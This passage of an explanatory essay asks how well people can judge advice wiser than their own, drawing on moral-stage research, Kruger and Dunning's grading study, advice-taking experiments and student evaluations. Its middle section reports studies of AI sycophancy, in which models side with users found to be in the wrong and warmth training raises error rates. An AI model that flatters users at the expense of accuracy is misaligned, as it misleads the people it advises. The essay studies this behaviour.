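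People could form the same preference with less understanding, by eliminating the arguments they can find fault with. Boom and colleagues think people reach a new stage by seeing what is wrong with their old way of reasoning, so they would be able to find fault with arguments from the stages they have passed. Someone who no longer thinks that the approval of friends settles what is right will reject a Stage 3 argument. She may then choose a Stage 5 argument because she sees nothing wrong with it. This would explain why people can tell arguments above their level from arguments below it, but have trouble ranking those above. She might also choose a bad argument if its faults were new to her.

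People may also have partly reached the stage above their own. Rest and colleagues think people use several kinds of reasoning at once and gradually rely more on the advanced ones. They reject Kohlberg's staircase model, in which each person stands on one step. Someone who usually reasons at Stage 3 may already use Stage 4 reasoning sometimes, which would make it less surprising that she can restate it.

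### Recognizing depth and liking how it sounds

People might also choose a higher-stage argument because it sounds impressive. Rest allowed for this when he developed the Defining Issues Test, or DIT, in the 1970s. The test presents six dilemmas, each with twelve short statements. People rate how important each statement is to the decision and rank the top four. Some of the statements sound lofty but mean nothing. One for the Heinz dilemma is about whether the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying. Researchers discard the answers of people who rank too many such statements highly, since those people may be choosing statements by how they sound.

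According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, people should give low ratings to statements that make no sense to them, as well as to those that seem simplistic. Many people evidently do, since the test's original checks, which also looked for inconsistent answers, typically led researchers to discard only a little over 10% of participants. Rest and colleagues thought these checks might have been too strict. They also report that DIT scores correlate at more than 0.6 with tests of how well people understand moral arguments. People who choose the advanced statements therefore tend to understand them, although the match is far from perfect.

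Gordon Pennycook and co-authors got a less reassuring result in their 2015 study *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. They used computer programs to combine fashionable words at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Students rated how profound the sentences were from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound", and about a quarter of the students gave an average of 3 or more. People who did worse on tests of reflective thinking tended to give the sentences higher ratings. That link was weaker for ordinary motivational quotations, so the more reflective participants weren't just harder to impress in general.

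Participants do different tasks in the two tests, which may explain part of the contrast. In the DIT, they rate how much a statement matters to a decision about Heinz, and a meaningless statement gives them nothing to use. Pennycook's participants only had to say whether a sentence was profound. If this difference matters, asking raters what the man should do after reading the wise-sounding answer about the loan would help them see through it. Nobody has tested that on these answers. The bad statements in both tests are also meaningless, which makes them easier to reject than advice that makes sense but is wrong.

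### If the stages are only a rough ranking

All the results on moral stages depend on Kohlberg's ranking, which has many critics. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that it favors reasoning about rules and rights over reasoning about care and relationships, and noted that he had developed it from interviews with boys. Rest and colleagues reply that sex accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in DIT scores, while education matters about 250 times as much. This addresses the charge that women score lower, but doesn't show that reasoning about rights is wiser than reasoning about care.

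Gilligan's objection matters for the loan because the DIT counts concern for people one loves as part of "personal interests", the least advanced of its three kinds of reasoning. By that standard, the wiser adviser might get little credit for noticing that the brother may be ashamed of his debts. Rest and colleagues themselves think Kohlberg's theory applies better to laws and institutions than to how people treat their families and friends. How far above her own level a rater can judge may therefore be different for questions about society than for a question about a brother.

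Other critics say that Kohlberg treated Western ideas as universal. Boom and colleagues studied Dutch and Russian students, but comparing the two groups can't settle the matter. The Russian students were younger, and they sorted cards laid out in a fixed order, whereas the Dutch students saw the statements in random order on a computer. Comparisons within each country are safer. Among both the 1998 Dutch students and the Russian eighth graders, those with higher scores on the separate test sorted the statements more as Kohlberg did, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.33. These results don't show whether people in other countries would agree on the order.

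Nicholas Emler and his colleagues argued that the difference between the highest stages is political, with conservatives preferring Stage 4 and liberals Stage 5. Boom and colleagues couldn't rule this out. If half the participants put Stage 4 on top and the other half Stage 5, the two stages would get the same average rank, just as if everyone had been guessing. The apparent limit on people's judgment could then be a disagreement between two groups that both understand the arguments. Researchers could check by having the same people sort several more sets and seeing whether each person keeps putting the same stage on top, which someone who was guessing would not do.

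One study failed to find the order at all. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, gave a version of the DIT to 234 people in three age groups. They were repeating a study that had supported Kohlberg's order, but whose oldest participants were 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students of moral philosophy. Hofmann and colleagues used mostly graduate students in education instead. They calculated where each stage fell on a single scale, on which higher stages and older people should have scored higher:

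| Stage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5A | 5B | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position on the scale | −2.56 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −0.54 | −3.44 | 3.45 |

Kohlberg had by then split Stage 5 in two, and one half, Stage 5B, came out below Stage 2. The oldest and youngest groups had almost identical averages. Hofmann and colleagues suspected that the test was at fault, not Kohlberg's theory. Stages 2, 3 and 4 came out in the expected order, though, and the clearest departure was above Stage 4, where Boom and colleagues' university students also stopped telling statements apart. That similarity is suggestive at best, because Hofmann and colleagues asked people which considerations were important, not which were wise.

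A person's own stage is also less fixed than the theory suggests. Nisan and Koriat had 49 high school pupils write justifications for choices in eight dilemmas, and scored them so that 100 points equaled one stage. The pupils averaged 336 when they defended a choice they had called right a month earlier, and 313 when they defended one they had called wrong. Differences between dilemmas were larger. Group averages ran from 257 to 278 on whether it is worse to steal money or to borrow it with a lie, and from 310 to 447 on another dilemma. A rater might therefore reason at a higher level about the Heinz dilemma than about a family loan, and the highest level she can judge might also differ between the two.

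Some of the findings hold even if the stages are only a rough ranking. Hardly anyone would dispute that "he might go to jail" is a poorer reason than one that also considers the wife, the druggist and the law. Boom and colleagues' participants agreed on which reasons were poorest but not on which were best, and people who did better on a separate test could order more of the scale. Neither finding depends on whether Stage 5 is wiser than Stage 4. The claim that people can restate arguments exactly one stage above their own is much less certain, because it depends on both the stages and the distances between them being real.

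### Grading other people's grammar tests

When a test has an answer key, researchers don't have to argue about which answers are better. For *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. On each question, students had to accept an underlined phrase or choose one of four alternatives. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter, who had averaged 9.2 correct answers, and the 19 in the top quarter, who had averaged 16.4. Each student graded five other students' tests without an answer key, estimating how many questions each person had got right.

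The grades the bottom group gave had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top group. Over the five tests, the bottom group's errors totaled 17.4 questions and the top group's 9.2, or about 3.5 and 1.8 questions per test. Kruger and Dunning then showed the students their own tests again. Having seen how the others had done, the top group raised their estimates of how they ranked against other students. The bottom group did not lower theirs, even though they had seen better tests than their own.

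The five tests averaged 13.3 correct answers, the same as the whole class, so most were better than a typical bottom-group test and worse than a typical top-group test. The weaker students were therefore mostly judging work above their own level, and they did so less accurately than the stronger students but better than chance. Kruger and Dunning did not report how well either group graded the best of the five tests, which would have been the most direct evidence.

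Suppose a student got 9 of the 20 questions right and grades other tests by comparing them with her own answers. She will give a perfect test 9 out of 20, because she will mark its other 11 answers wrong. She will give a higher grade, 14, to a student who got only the same 9 questions right but made 5 of the same mistakes. The actual students graded more accurately than this, perhaps because they sometimes recognized a correct answer they hadn't chosen themselves.

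In a 2015 review, *On Identifying Human Capital*, David Dunning argued more generally that people use their own knowledge to judge other people's, so they can spot work that falls short of it more easily than work that goes beyond it. An outstanding performer or an unusually good idea can go unrecognized because too few people know enough to see what is good about it. Kruger and Dunning quote the psychologist Richard Nisbett's joke that the sooner people realized his colleague Amos Tversky was smarter than they were, the smarter they must be. Boom and colleagues' participants similarly agreed more about the worst statements than about the best, and the groups in Laughlin's experiments were better at rejecting implausible hypotheses than at finding correct ones.

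The graders of the grammar tests saw only answers, but an adviser can also give reasons. Kruger and Dunning also found that a short lesson in logic helped students judge which of their own answers were correct. So where people's judgment is limited by what they know, learning more can raise that limit.

### What the statistical criticisms affect

The term "Dunning-Kruger effect" usually refers to a different finding from the same paper, that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most. In Kruger and Dunning's logic test, students in the bottom quarter thought on average that they had done better than 62% of the class, while those in the top quarter thought they had done better than 68%.

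An article in Fortune (2023) explains why comparing such guesses with people's true ranks exaggerates the effect. Students in the bottom quarter do better, on average, than only 12.5% of the class, so a guess of 62% is 49.5 percentage points too high. If every student guessed 65%, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 22.5, even though no student knew more about their own ability than any other. Luck adds to the pattern, because some people end up in the bottom quarter by having a bad day. If they guess based on how well they usually do, their guesses look inflated.

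These criticisms apply to people's estimates of their own rank. They don't explain why weaker students were worse at grading others, because Kruger and Dunning compared those grades with the five test-takers' actual scores. Luck on the first test probably made the difference look smaller than it was, since some students in the bottom group would have known more grammar than their scores suggested, and some in the top group less.

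The grading result has other weaknesses. It comes from 36 students at one university, who each graded five tests. A difference that size would arise by chance a little less than one time in twenty. Kruger and Dunning left out the middle half of the class, so the study doesn't show whether grading improves steadily with skill. Students who made little effort on the first test may also have made little effort at grading, so part of the difference may reflect motivation.

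### The rater's ceiling

A rater's ceiling is the quality above which she can no longer tell better advice from worse. To find it, a researcher would give her pairs of answers whose true order is known and count how often she picks the better one. She would pick it clearly more than half the time below her ceiling, but only about half the time above it. She may even pick it less than half the time if better answers look like mistakes to her, as they do to a student who grades other people's answers against her own. A rater with a ceiling therefore differs from one who is equally unreliable at every level.

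In the moral studies, the highest level people can judge seems to be at or somewhat above their own. The university students in Boom and colleagues' 1998 study scored about a quarter of the way from Stage 3 to Stage 4 on the separate test, and as a group they could order statements up to Stage 4. The Russian eighth graders scored just below Stage 3 and could order statements up to about Stage 3. These gaps of less than one stage could be even smaller, because the separate test had no answers above Stage 4 and may have scored the best students too low. In the restating experiments, people could accurately understand statements at most one stage above their own. The grammar study doesn't show exactly how far above their own level people can judge, but the weaker students could, to some extent, judge work that was mostly better than theirs.

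None of these studies measured how far above their own level people can judge personal advice. They suggest that a rater can recognize advice somewhat better than her own, especially if the weaker advice has faults she has learned to see. The woman who would have refused the loan may well notice that her answer ignores the man's wife and, if she is willing to give up her own opinion, prefer the wiser answer. If a still wiser adviser then wrote a fourth answer, she might like it just as much and not know which of the two the man should follow.

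## When better advice looks wrong, cold or naive

When a rater can't tell which of two answers is wiser, she will pick the wiser one less than half the time if something about it puts her off. It may look wrong because it contradicts what she would have said, cold because it lacks the agreement or comfort she expects, or naive because it recommends trusting someone she wouldn't trust. Bad advice often looks that way too, so she can't fix the problem by choosing whichever answer she dislikes.

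### Advice that contradicts the rater's own answer

The woman who would have refused the loan thinks the man should keep his money. Suppose an adviser wrote this:

> Pay the whole rent this week. If the landlord evicts your brother, he will move in with you or your parents, and that will cost the family more than $4,000. His unpaid loans are a good reason not to expect this money back, but not to let him lose his home.

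The rater sees someone telling the man to hand $4,000 to a brother who has already failed twice to repay him. She compared losing the money with keeping it, while the adviser compared paying the rent with what the family would pay after an eviction. Who is right depends on facts about the family, such as whether the brother has anywhere else to go. But the rater may never ask about those facts, because the advice opens with the opposite of her answer.

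People tend to give advice too little weight once they have an answer of their own. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). In experiments of this kind, a participant estimates something like the year of a historical event, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final one. Researchers calculate how far she moved towards the advice:

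weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 1850, hears 1900 and settles on 1865 has given the advice a weight of 15/50, or 0.3. When two people are equally good at such questions and make unrelated errors, the best weight is about 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants gave their own opinions more weight than the advice, and later studies have commonly found weights between 0.2 and 0.4. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv found that people discounted advice more the further it was from their own opinion. That is sensible when the advice is absurd, but it also leads people to discount good advice most heavily when their own estimate is far off.

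Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but usually don't know their adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, which hurts advisers whose best advice looks like a mistake.

The man can reasonably discount the advice on some points, because he knows his brother and the adviser doesn't. A paid rater doesn't have that reason, because she has read the same message as the adviser.

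The man must either pay the rent or not, so his decision can't be partly right in the way an estimate of a year can. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) covers this kind of decision. It combines ten datasets in which people chose between two answers, with and without advice from an AI system. For example, dermatologists judged skin lesions, and other participants judged whether videos were deepfakes or whether offenders would be arrested again. The data cover more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people.

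Berger and colleagues compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer before deciding, with one in which the person and the AI answer separately. If the two disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers calculated the results of this second arrangement from answers people had given without advice, rather than testing it live. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's answer, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

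The difference came from disagreements. When the AI contradicted people, they rejected its answer 80% of the time if it was wrong, but this is less impressive given that they also rejected it 66% of the time if it was right.

### Poor discrimination and a high threshold

People can misuse advice because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because they are too reluctant to follow any of it. Signal detection theory, originally a way to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two problems.

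Suppose every piece of advice that contradicts a rater gives her an impression of how sound it is. Correct advice seems sounder on average, but the impressions vary, so some incorrect advice seems sounder than some correct advice. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and incorrect advice make on her, in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Her response threshold is how sound advice must seem before she gives up her own answer. Its measure, c, is positive if she leans towards rejecting advice and negative if she leans towards accepting it.

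Researchers calculate both from the share of correct advice she accepts, called the hit rate (HR), and the share of incorrect advice she accepts, called the false alarm rate (FAR):

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. Berger and colleagues' participants had an average hit rate of 34% and an average false alarm rate of 20%. The z values are −0.41 and −0.84, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Someone with that sensitivity who saw one correct and one incorrect piece of advice would pick the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. These figures are pooled across datasets that differed a good deal.

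The AI contradicted people and was right in about 210 of every 1,000 cases, and contradicted them and was wrong in about 130. The rounded rates show roughly how many of those 340 disagreements would end in a correct answer under different ways of responding:

| How the person responds when the AI disagrees | Correct answers out of 340 |
| --- | --- |
| Always keeps her own answer | 130 |
| Responds as the participants did | 175 |
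| Always takes the AI's answer | 210 |
| Has the same sensitivity (0.43) and the best possible threshold | 215 |
| Has a sensitivity of 2 and the best possible threshold | 288 |

A rater with a sensitivity of 0.43 does barely better by judging each piece of advice than by accepting all of it. If her employer told her to be more open-minded, she would lower her threshold and accept more of both the good advice and the bad. To get much beyond 210, she would need to become better at telling good advice from bad.

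The second person in the scheme also gets about 210 right. She sides with the AI in 71% of cases where it is right and 53% of cases where it is wrong. Treating those shares as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a sensitivity of about 0.48, barely higher than that of the people who saw the advice. She does better mainly because she isn't defending an earlier answer of her own.

Weaker performers had more to gain from advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how weaker and stronger performers responded to it. In the most extreme dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have matched or beaten the AI by accepting more of its answers, without getting any better at judging reviews.

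Every question in the ten datasets has two possible answers, one of them correct, so when a person and the AI disagree about a skin lesion, one of them must be right. But a rater and an adviser who disagree about the loan may both be wrong. The people in these studies also mostly saw an answer without reasons, while the adviser in the example explains what an eviction would cost. People might be better at telling good advice from bad when they can weigh reasons, or worse when nobody can tell them afterwards who was right.

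### Advice that withholds agreement or comfort

Advice can also put a rater off without contradicting her. Suppose the man gets this reply:

> You have told me a lot about your brother's failings but nothing about what happens to him if you refuse. I think you have decided to say no and want my approval, but I won't give it. You lent him money a second time before he had repaid the first loan, so he had some reason to think repayment didn't matter to you. I would find out what he is facing before deciding.

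The rater sees a worried man who asked for help and got criticism. She might agree that he should refuse but still give the reply a lower score for being unkind. The adviser noticed that the man was asking for permission and would learn nothing from getting it.

Some of the best evidence on how people rate such replies comes from research on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Their expanded version, published in *Science* in 2026 under the same title, added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

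They first measured how often AI models take the user's side. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts, without knowing the forum's verdict, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Some got a model that approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others got one that tended to disapprove. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been, how willing they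 were to make amends, and how good the advice was. The table gives the estimated effect of getting the approving reply instead of the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
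| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants rated the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving models more and were more willing to use them again. Many called those models "objective", "fair" or "honest". By the forum's standard, though, the disapproving replies did participants more good. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

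In the live chats, the approving model's advantage of 0.46 points, or 9%, implies that the disapproving model still averaged about 5 out of 7, so these results don't show that people reject cold advice outright. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody had to choose between them. Still, if an AI developer trained a model to raise such ratings, a small, consistent advantage would be enough to push the model towards approval.

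Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the approving and disapproving replies with a neutral one, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much participants rewarded approval and how much they penalized disapproval. The disapproving model also wasn't necessarily wiser. In the live chats, the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and no forum had judged them. Some participants who rated the disapproving model lower may have been in the right.

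Participants seem to have responded more to the reply's judgment of them than to its tone. In one experiment, half the replies sounded friendly and human and the other half neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Readers also rated the two kinds of reply about equal in quality.

Tone and content are harder to separate in an AI model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 AI replies from real conversations and had a model rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warmer models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more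 often than the originals. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. Training the models to use friendlier wording had evidently also made them less likely to state unwelcome truths.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on colder versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the extra training alone can't explain the warmer models' higher error rates. The tests mostly used factual questions. The researchers suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they didn't test this by asking people to rate the answers. If they are right, raters who prefer the warmer of two models will sometimes choose the less accurate one. OpenAI had already withdrawn a ChatGPT update in 2025 for being too sycophantic.

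Cheng and colleagues' participants judged replies about their own behavior, real or imagined. Paid raters usually judge advice to someone else, so they might mind criticism less. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked 161 such outsiders to rate replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Each post had four replies: the highest-rated comment, another well-rated comment, and answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer, more capable GPT-5. The raters included teachers, counselors, personal trainers and human resources staff. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but add that they "may not technically be".

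The raters scored both models above the Reddit comments. They scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 for effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness, fit to the person, and whether they would ask the same source again. GPT-5 did better only on sycophancy, because the raters thought its advice was aimed a little less at pleasing the person. So people who give advice for a living also preferred, on the other measures, the model they found slightly more sycophantic.

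The preference is weaker than it sounds. When the same raters ranked the four replies from best to worst, the two models ranked about equally. When they ranked the replies by long-term benefit, GPT-4o's lead was not statistically significant. GPT-4o may also have given better advice about self-discipline, and the raters had no evidence of that beyond their own judgment.

In a second study, Kumar and colleagues used the raters' suggestions to revise some of the replies, but this did not reliably make the advice more popular. A new group of 49 raters ranked Reddit comments revised with the suggestions last, and comments that an AI had revised without them first. However, the comments revised with the suggestions averaged about 120 words, compared with 317 for those revised without them, so the raters may just have preferred longer, more thorough replies.

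### Advice that recommends trust

A third adviser might write:

> Tell your brother that he no longer owes you for the two old loans. Then ask him how much he owes other people, and believe him unless the paperwork shows otherwise. He has been avoiding you because he owes you money. Once he has nothing to hide, you can work out the rent together.

To the rater, this adviser sounds naive about people like the brother, because forgiving the debts appears to reward him for not paying. But the adviser saw that the man gives up very little by forgiving them, since he probably won't get the money back anyway, and that the debts give the brother a reason to lie about his finances. The advice could still fail, because the brother might conclude that he never has to repay anyone.

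In *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019), Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht studied why people might think less of an adviser for trusting others. They defined cynicism as the belief that people act mainly out of self-interest. In four studies, participants tended to think that cynical people were better at tasks requiring intelligence. But in data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill.

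Most participants in Nancy Carter and Mark Weber's *Not Pollyannas* (2010) expected distrustful people to be better at spotting liars. But when people watched recorded job interviews in which some applicants lied, the more trusting viewers were better at identifying the liars. A rater who relied on the common view would therefore tend to credit the wrong adviser with being good at detecting lies.

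This doesn't show that advice to trust someone is usually right. Stavrova and Ehlebracht found that capable people were more cynical in countries where cynicism was warranted, which suggests that they were adjusting to the evidence. The brother's two unpaid loans are also evidence about whether to trust him. Intelligence may not be what makes people trusting, since people who do well in life may have had fewer bad experiences with others. The studies make it likely that raters see advice to trust as less clever than advice to refuse, but they didn't test this directly, because participants judged people's abilities rather than advice.

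Coldness can help an adviser in the same way. For *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), Teresa Amabile had people read excerpts from favorable and unfavorable book reviews. Readers thought the negative reviewers were less kind and likable than the positive ones but more intelligent, competent and expert, even when other judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants rated disapproving advice lower and trusted its source less. The most likely reason is that Amabile's readers hadn't written the books. People may admire harshness towards others but dislike it towards themselves. If so, the man would score the cold reply about the loan lower than a stranger would, and the stranger might even find it perceptive. Kumar and colleagues' raters were strangers to the people asking for advice and still scored GPT-4o higher,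 but neither of its competitors had a harsh style. A direct test would have the person with the problem and an outsider rate the same critical and uncritical replies.

All of these tendencies favor the flat refusal. It matches what the rater already thinks. It is favorable to the man, who would probably like to say no, and harsh only about his brother. Raters may also take the low opinion of his brother as a sign of experience.

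### Most advice that looks wrong is wrong

Even so, advice doesn't deserve trust just for seeming wrong, since plenty of advice looks wrong because it is. Fraudsters and cranks also tell doubters that they aren't ready to understand. Whether a rater should take a second look depends on how much of the advice that looks wrong to her is wiser than her own.

Bayes' rule gives the answer if she knows three numbers. Suppose that 5% of the advice she sees is wiser than what she would have written. Suppose also that 60% of this wiser advice looks wrong to her, and so does 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 are wiser, and 30 of those look wrong. Of the other 950, 285 look wrong. She therefore sees 315 pieces that look wrong, of which 30 are wiser than her own:

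P(wiser | looks wrong) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.03 / 0.315 ≈ 9.5%

If a person rejects all advice that looks wrong to her, her own answer will be at least as good as the rejected advice about nine times out of ten. But she will also reject 30 of the 50 pieces of advice that could have improved on her answer.

These numbers are invented, and they favor strange advice. They make wiser advice twice as likely as other advice to look wrong, so looking wrong raises the chance that advice is wiser from 5% to 9.5%. But Boom and colleagues' sorting study suggested that people are better at spotting poor answers than at recognizing excellent ones, and more of the bad advice would look wrong to a rater who is good at spotting it. The table shows how much that chance depends on this skill and on how often the adviser is wiser than the rater.

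| Advice wiser than the rater's own | Wiser advice that looks wrong | Other advice that looks wrong | Chance that advice which looks wrong is wiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 80% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 67% |

The objection is therefore strong against a stranger's advice and much weaker against a very good adviser's. With the 60% and 30% rates, advice that looks wrong is probably wiser if the adviser is wiser than the rater more than a third of the time. In Berger and colleagues' data, where the questions had correct answers, the AI systems were right in 77% of all cases and in about 62% of the cases where they contradicted someone, so rejecting their advice because it looked wrong was usually a mistake.

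### Evidence that would change the odds

Odds make it easier to add further evidence. A chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Wiser advice is twice as likely as other advice to look wrong, so the odds become 2 to 19, a chance of about 9.5%. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more often it appears with wiser advice than with other advice. To reach even odds, the further evidence would have to multiply them by 9.5.

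One kind of evidence is a reason the rater can check. The adviser who recommended paying the rent claimed that the brother would move in with the family, and the man can ask his parents whether that is true. Suppose that, among advice that looks wrong, 60% of the wiser advice points out something important that the rater had missed and can confirm, but only 10% of the rest does. Finding such a point multiplies the odds that the advice is wiser by 6, raising them to 12 to 19, a probability of about 39%. The rater would still have reason to hesitate, but dismissing the advice on sight would no longer be sensible.

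An adviser's record matters because it helps people estimate how likely the advice is to be right before they judge its content. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people don't know that record in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. Depending on the group, the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for blind guessing.

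Participants who didn't know how accurate the AI was did worse with the 20%-accurate AI than they had done alone. When Bhattacharya and colleagues told participants its accuracy, the participants relied on it less and the loss disappeared. The 60%-accurate AI helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy. The participants had expected the AI to be good, so they trusted a poor adviser about as much as that expectation justified. Berger and colleagues' participants made the opposite mistake, ignoring good advisers too often. In both cases, people who can't judge the advice itself rely on a general belief about the adviser, which can be too favorable or too unfavorable.

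A second opinion can help if it is independent. Suppose another adviser, who hasn't seen the first reply, would make the same surprising recommendation half the time if it is wiser, and a tenth of the time if it isn't. Agreement would multiply the odds that the recommendation is wiser by 5, raising them to 10 to 19, or about 34%. If a third adviser of the same kind also agreed, the odds would rise to 50 to 19, or about 72%.

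Real second opinions may be much less informative. In Berger and colleagues' scheme, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Her agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the AI is right by only about 1.3, which raises the probability from 62% to 68%. Cases that mislead one person often mislead the next. Two AI models trained on much the same text may also share mistakes, and three friends with the same view of family debts may all tell the man to refuse.

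A 9.5% chance that the adviser is right doesn't justify following advice that looks wrong, but it can justify a little effort to check it. If the man pays the rent and the adviser is mistaken, he loses $4,000. Before he refuses, though, he can phone his parents and ask whether his brother would have to move in with them.

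## Judging advice by what happens after it is followed

People can judge advice they don't understand if they can see what happens when someone follows it. The Go professionals who doubted AlphaGo's move 37 could see its value once the stone proved useful later in the game. Similarly, the man can pay the landlord instead of lending his brother the money, without understanding why he should, and see after a few months whether his brother still has a home. But he may not be able to tell how much the advice contributed to the outcome.

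### When advice is a credence good

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), give the examples of petrol, which buyers already know, clothes, which they can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, because the expert who sells the service also tells customers what they need.

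Winand Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) describes how results can mislead such customers in both directions. New brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, and a patient can recover well from losing a healthy appendix. But a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last dental checkup.

Some advice is easy to judge by its results. Someone who asks the way to the station finds out within minutes whether the directions were right. Only part of the loan advice can be checked this way. If the adviser says that the landlord will accept a direct payment, the man will know within days. But suppose he asks to see the landlord's letter and his brother drops the request. The man may have avoided paying for his brother's gambling, or he may have humiliated someone who had mislaid a letter. Advice is a credence good to the extent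 that a person who knows how things turned out still can't tell whether it was good. Advice that prevents trouble is especially hard to judge, because when it works, the person sees no trouble and can't tell whether there would have been any.

A paid rater is in a worse position than the man, because she scores the answer and moves on to the next one. She doesn't learn even from the results he can see unless someone contacts him later and tells her what happened.

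### Student evaluations and later grades

Researchers have rarely measured both how people rate personal advice and how it turns out. They have done so more often for teaching, which students also have to judge before they know how useful it will be.

The most informative data come from the United States Air Force Academy, which Carrell and West (2010) studied in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* The academy assigns students to introductory calculus professors at random, so better students can't seek out better professors. All sections have the same syllabus and exams, and the professors divide the grading by question, so the same professor grades a given question for every student. Students must then take more advanced courses in mathematics and engineering. Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' grades in calculus and in the later courses.

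Carrell and West then ranked the calculus professors by these two estimates and by the average score students gave for how well the professor had helped them learn. Student evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with the effect on calculus grades, but −0.31 with the effect on later grades. The professor who came last for later grades ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh for calculus grades. Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Carrell and West guessed that these professors may have kept more closely to what was on the exam, which all the professors saw in advance.

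These differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's calculus score by about 0.6% of the available points, and the effect on later courses was similar in size. The rankings may also exaggerate how much the two kinds of teaching conflict. The professors' ranks for calculus grades and for later grades had a correlation of −0.68, but Carrell and West's direct estimates of the same relationship imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not statistically significant. The evaluation results are more consistent. On all six evaluation questions they reported, students of professors with higher scores did worse later, though the evidence was weak for three of the questions.

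How accurate the evaluations seem therefore depends on when the researchers looked. If they had stopped at the calculus exam, they would have concluded that students can recognize good teaching. Likewise, someone who checks on the man a week after he refuses the loan might find him relieved and $4,000 better off, but his brother loses his home months later.

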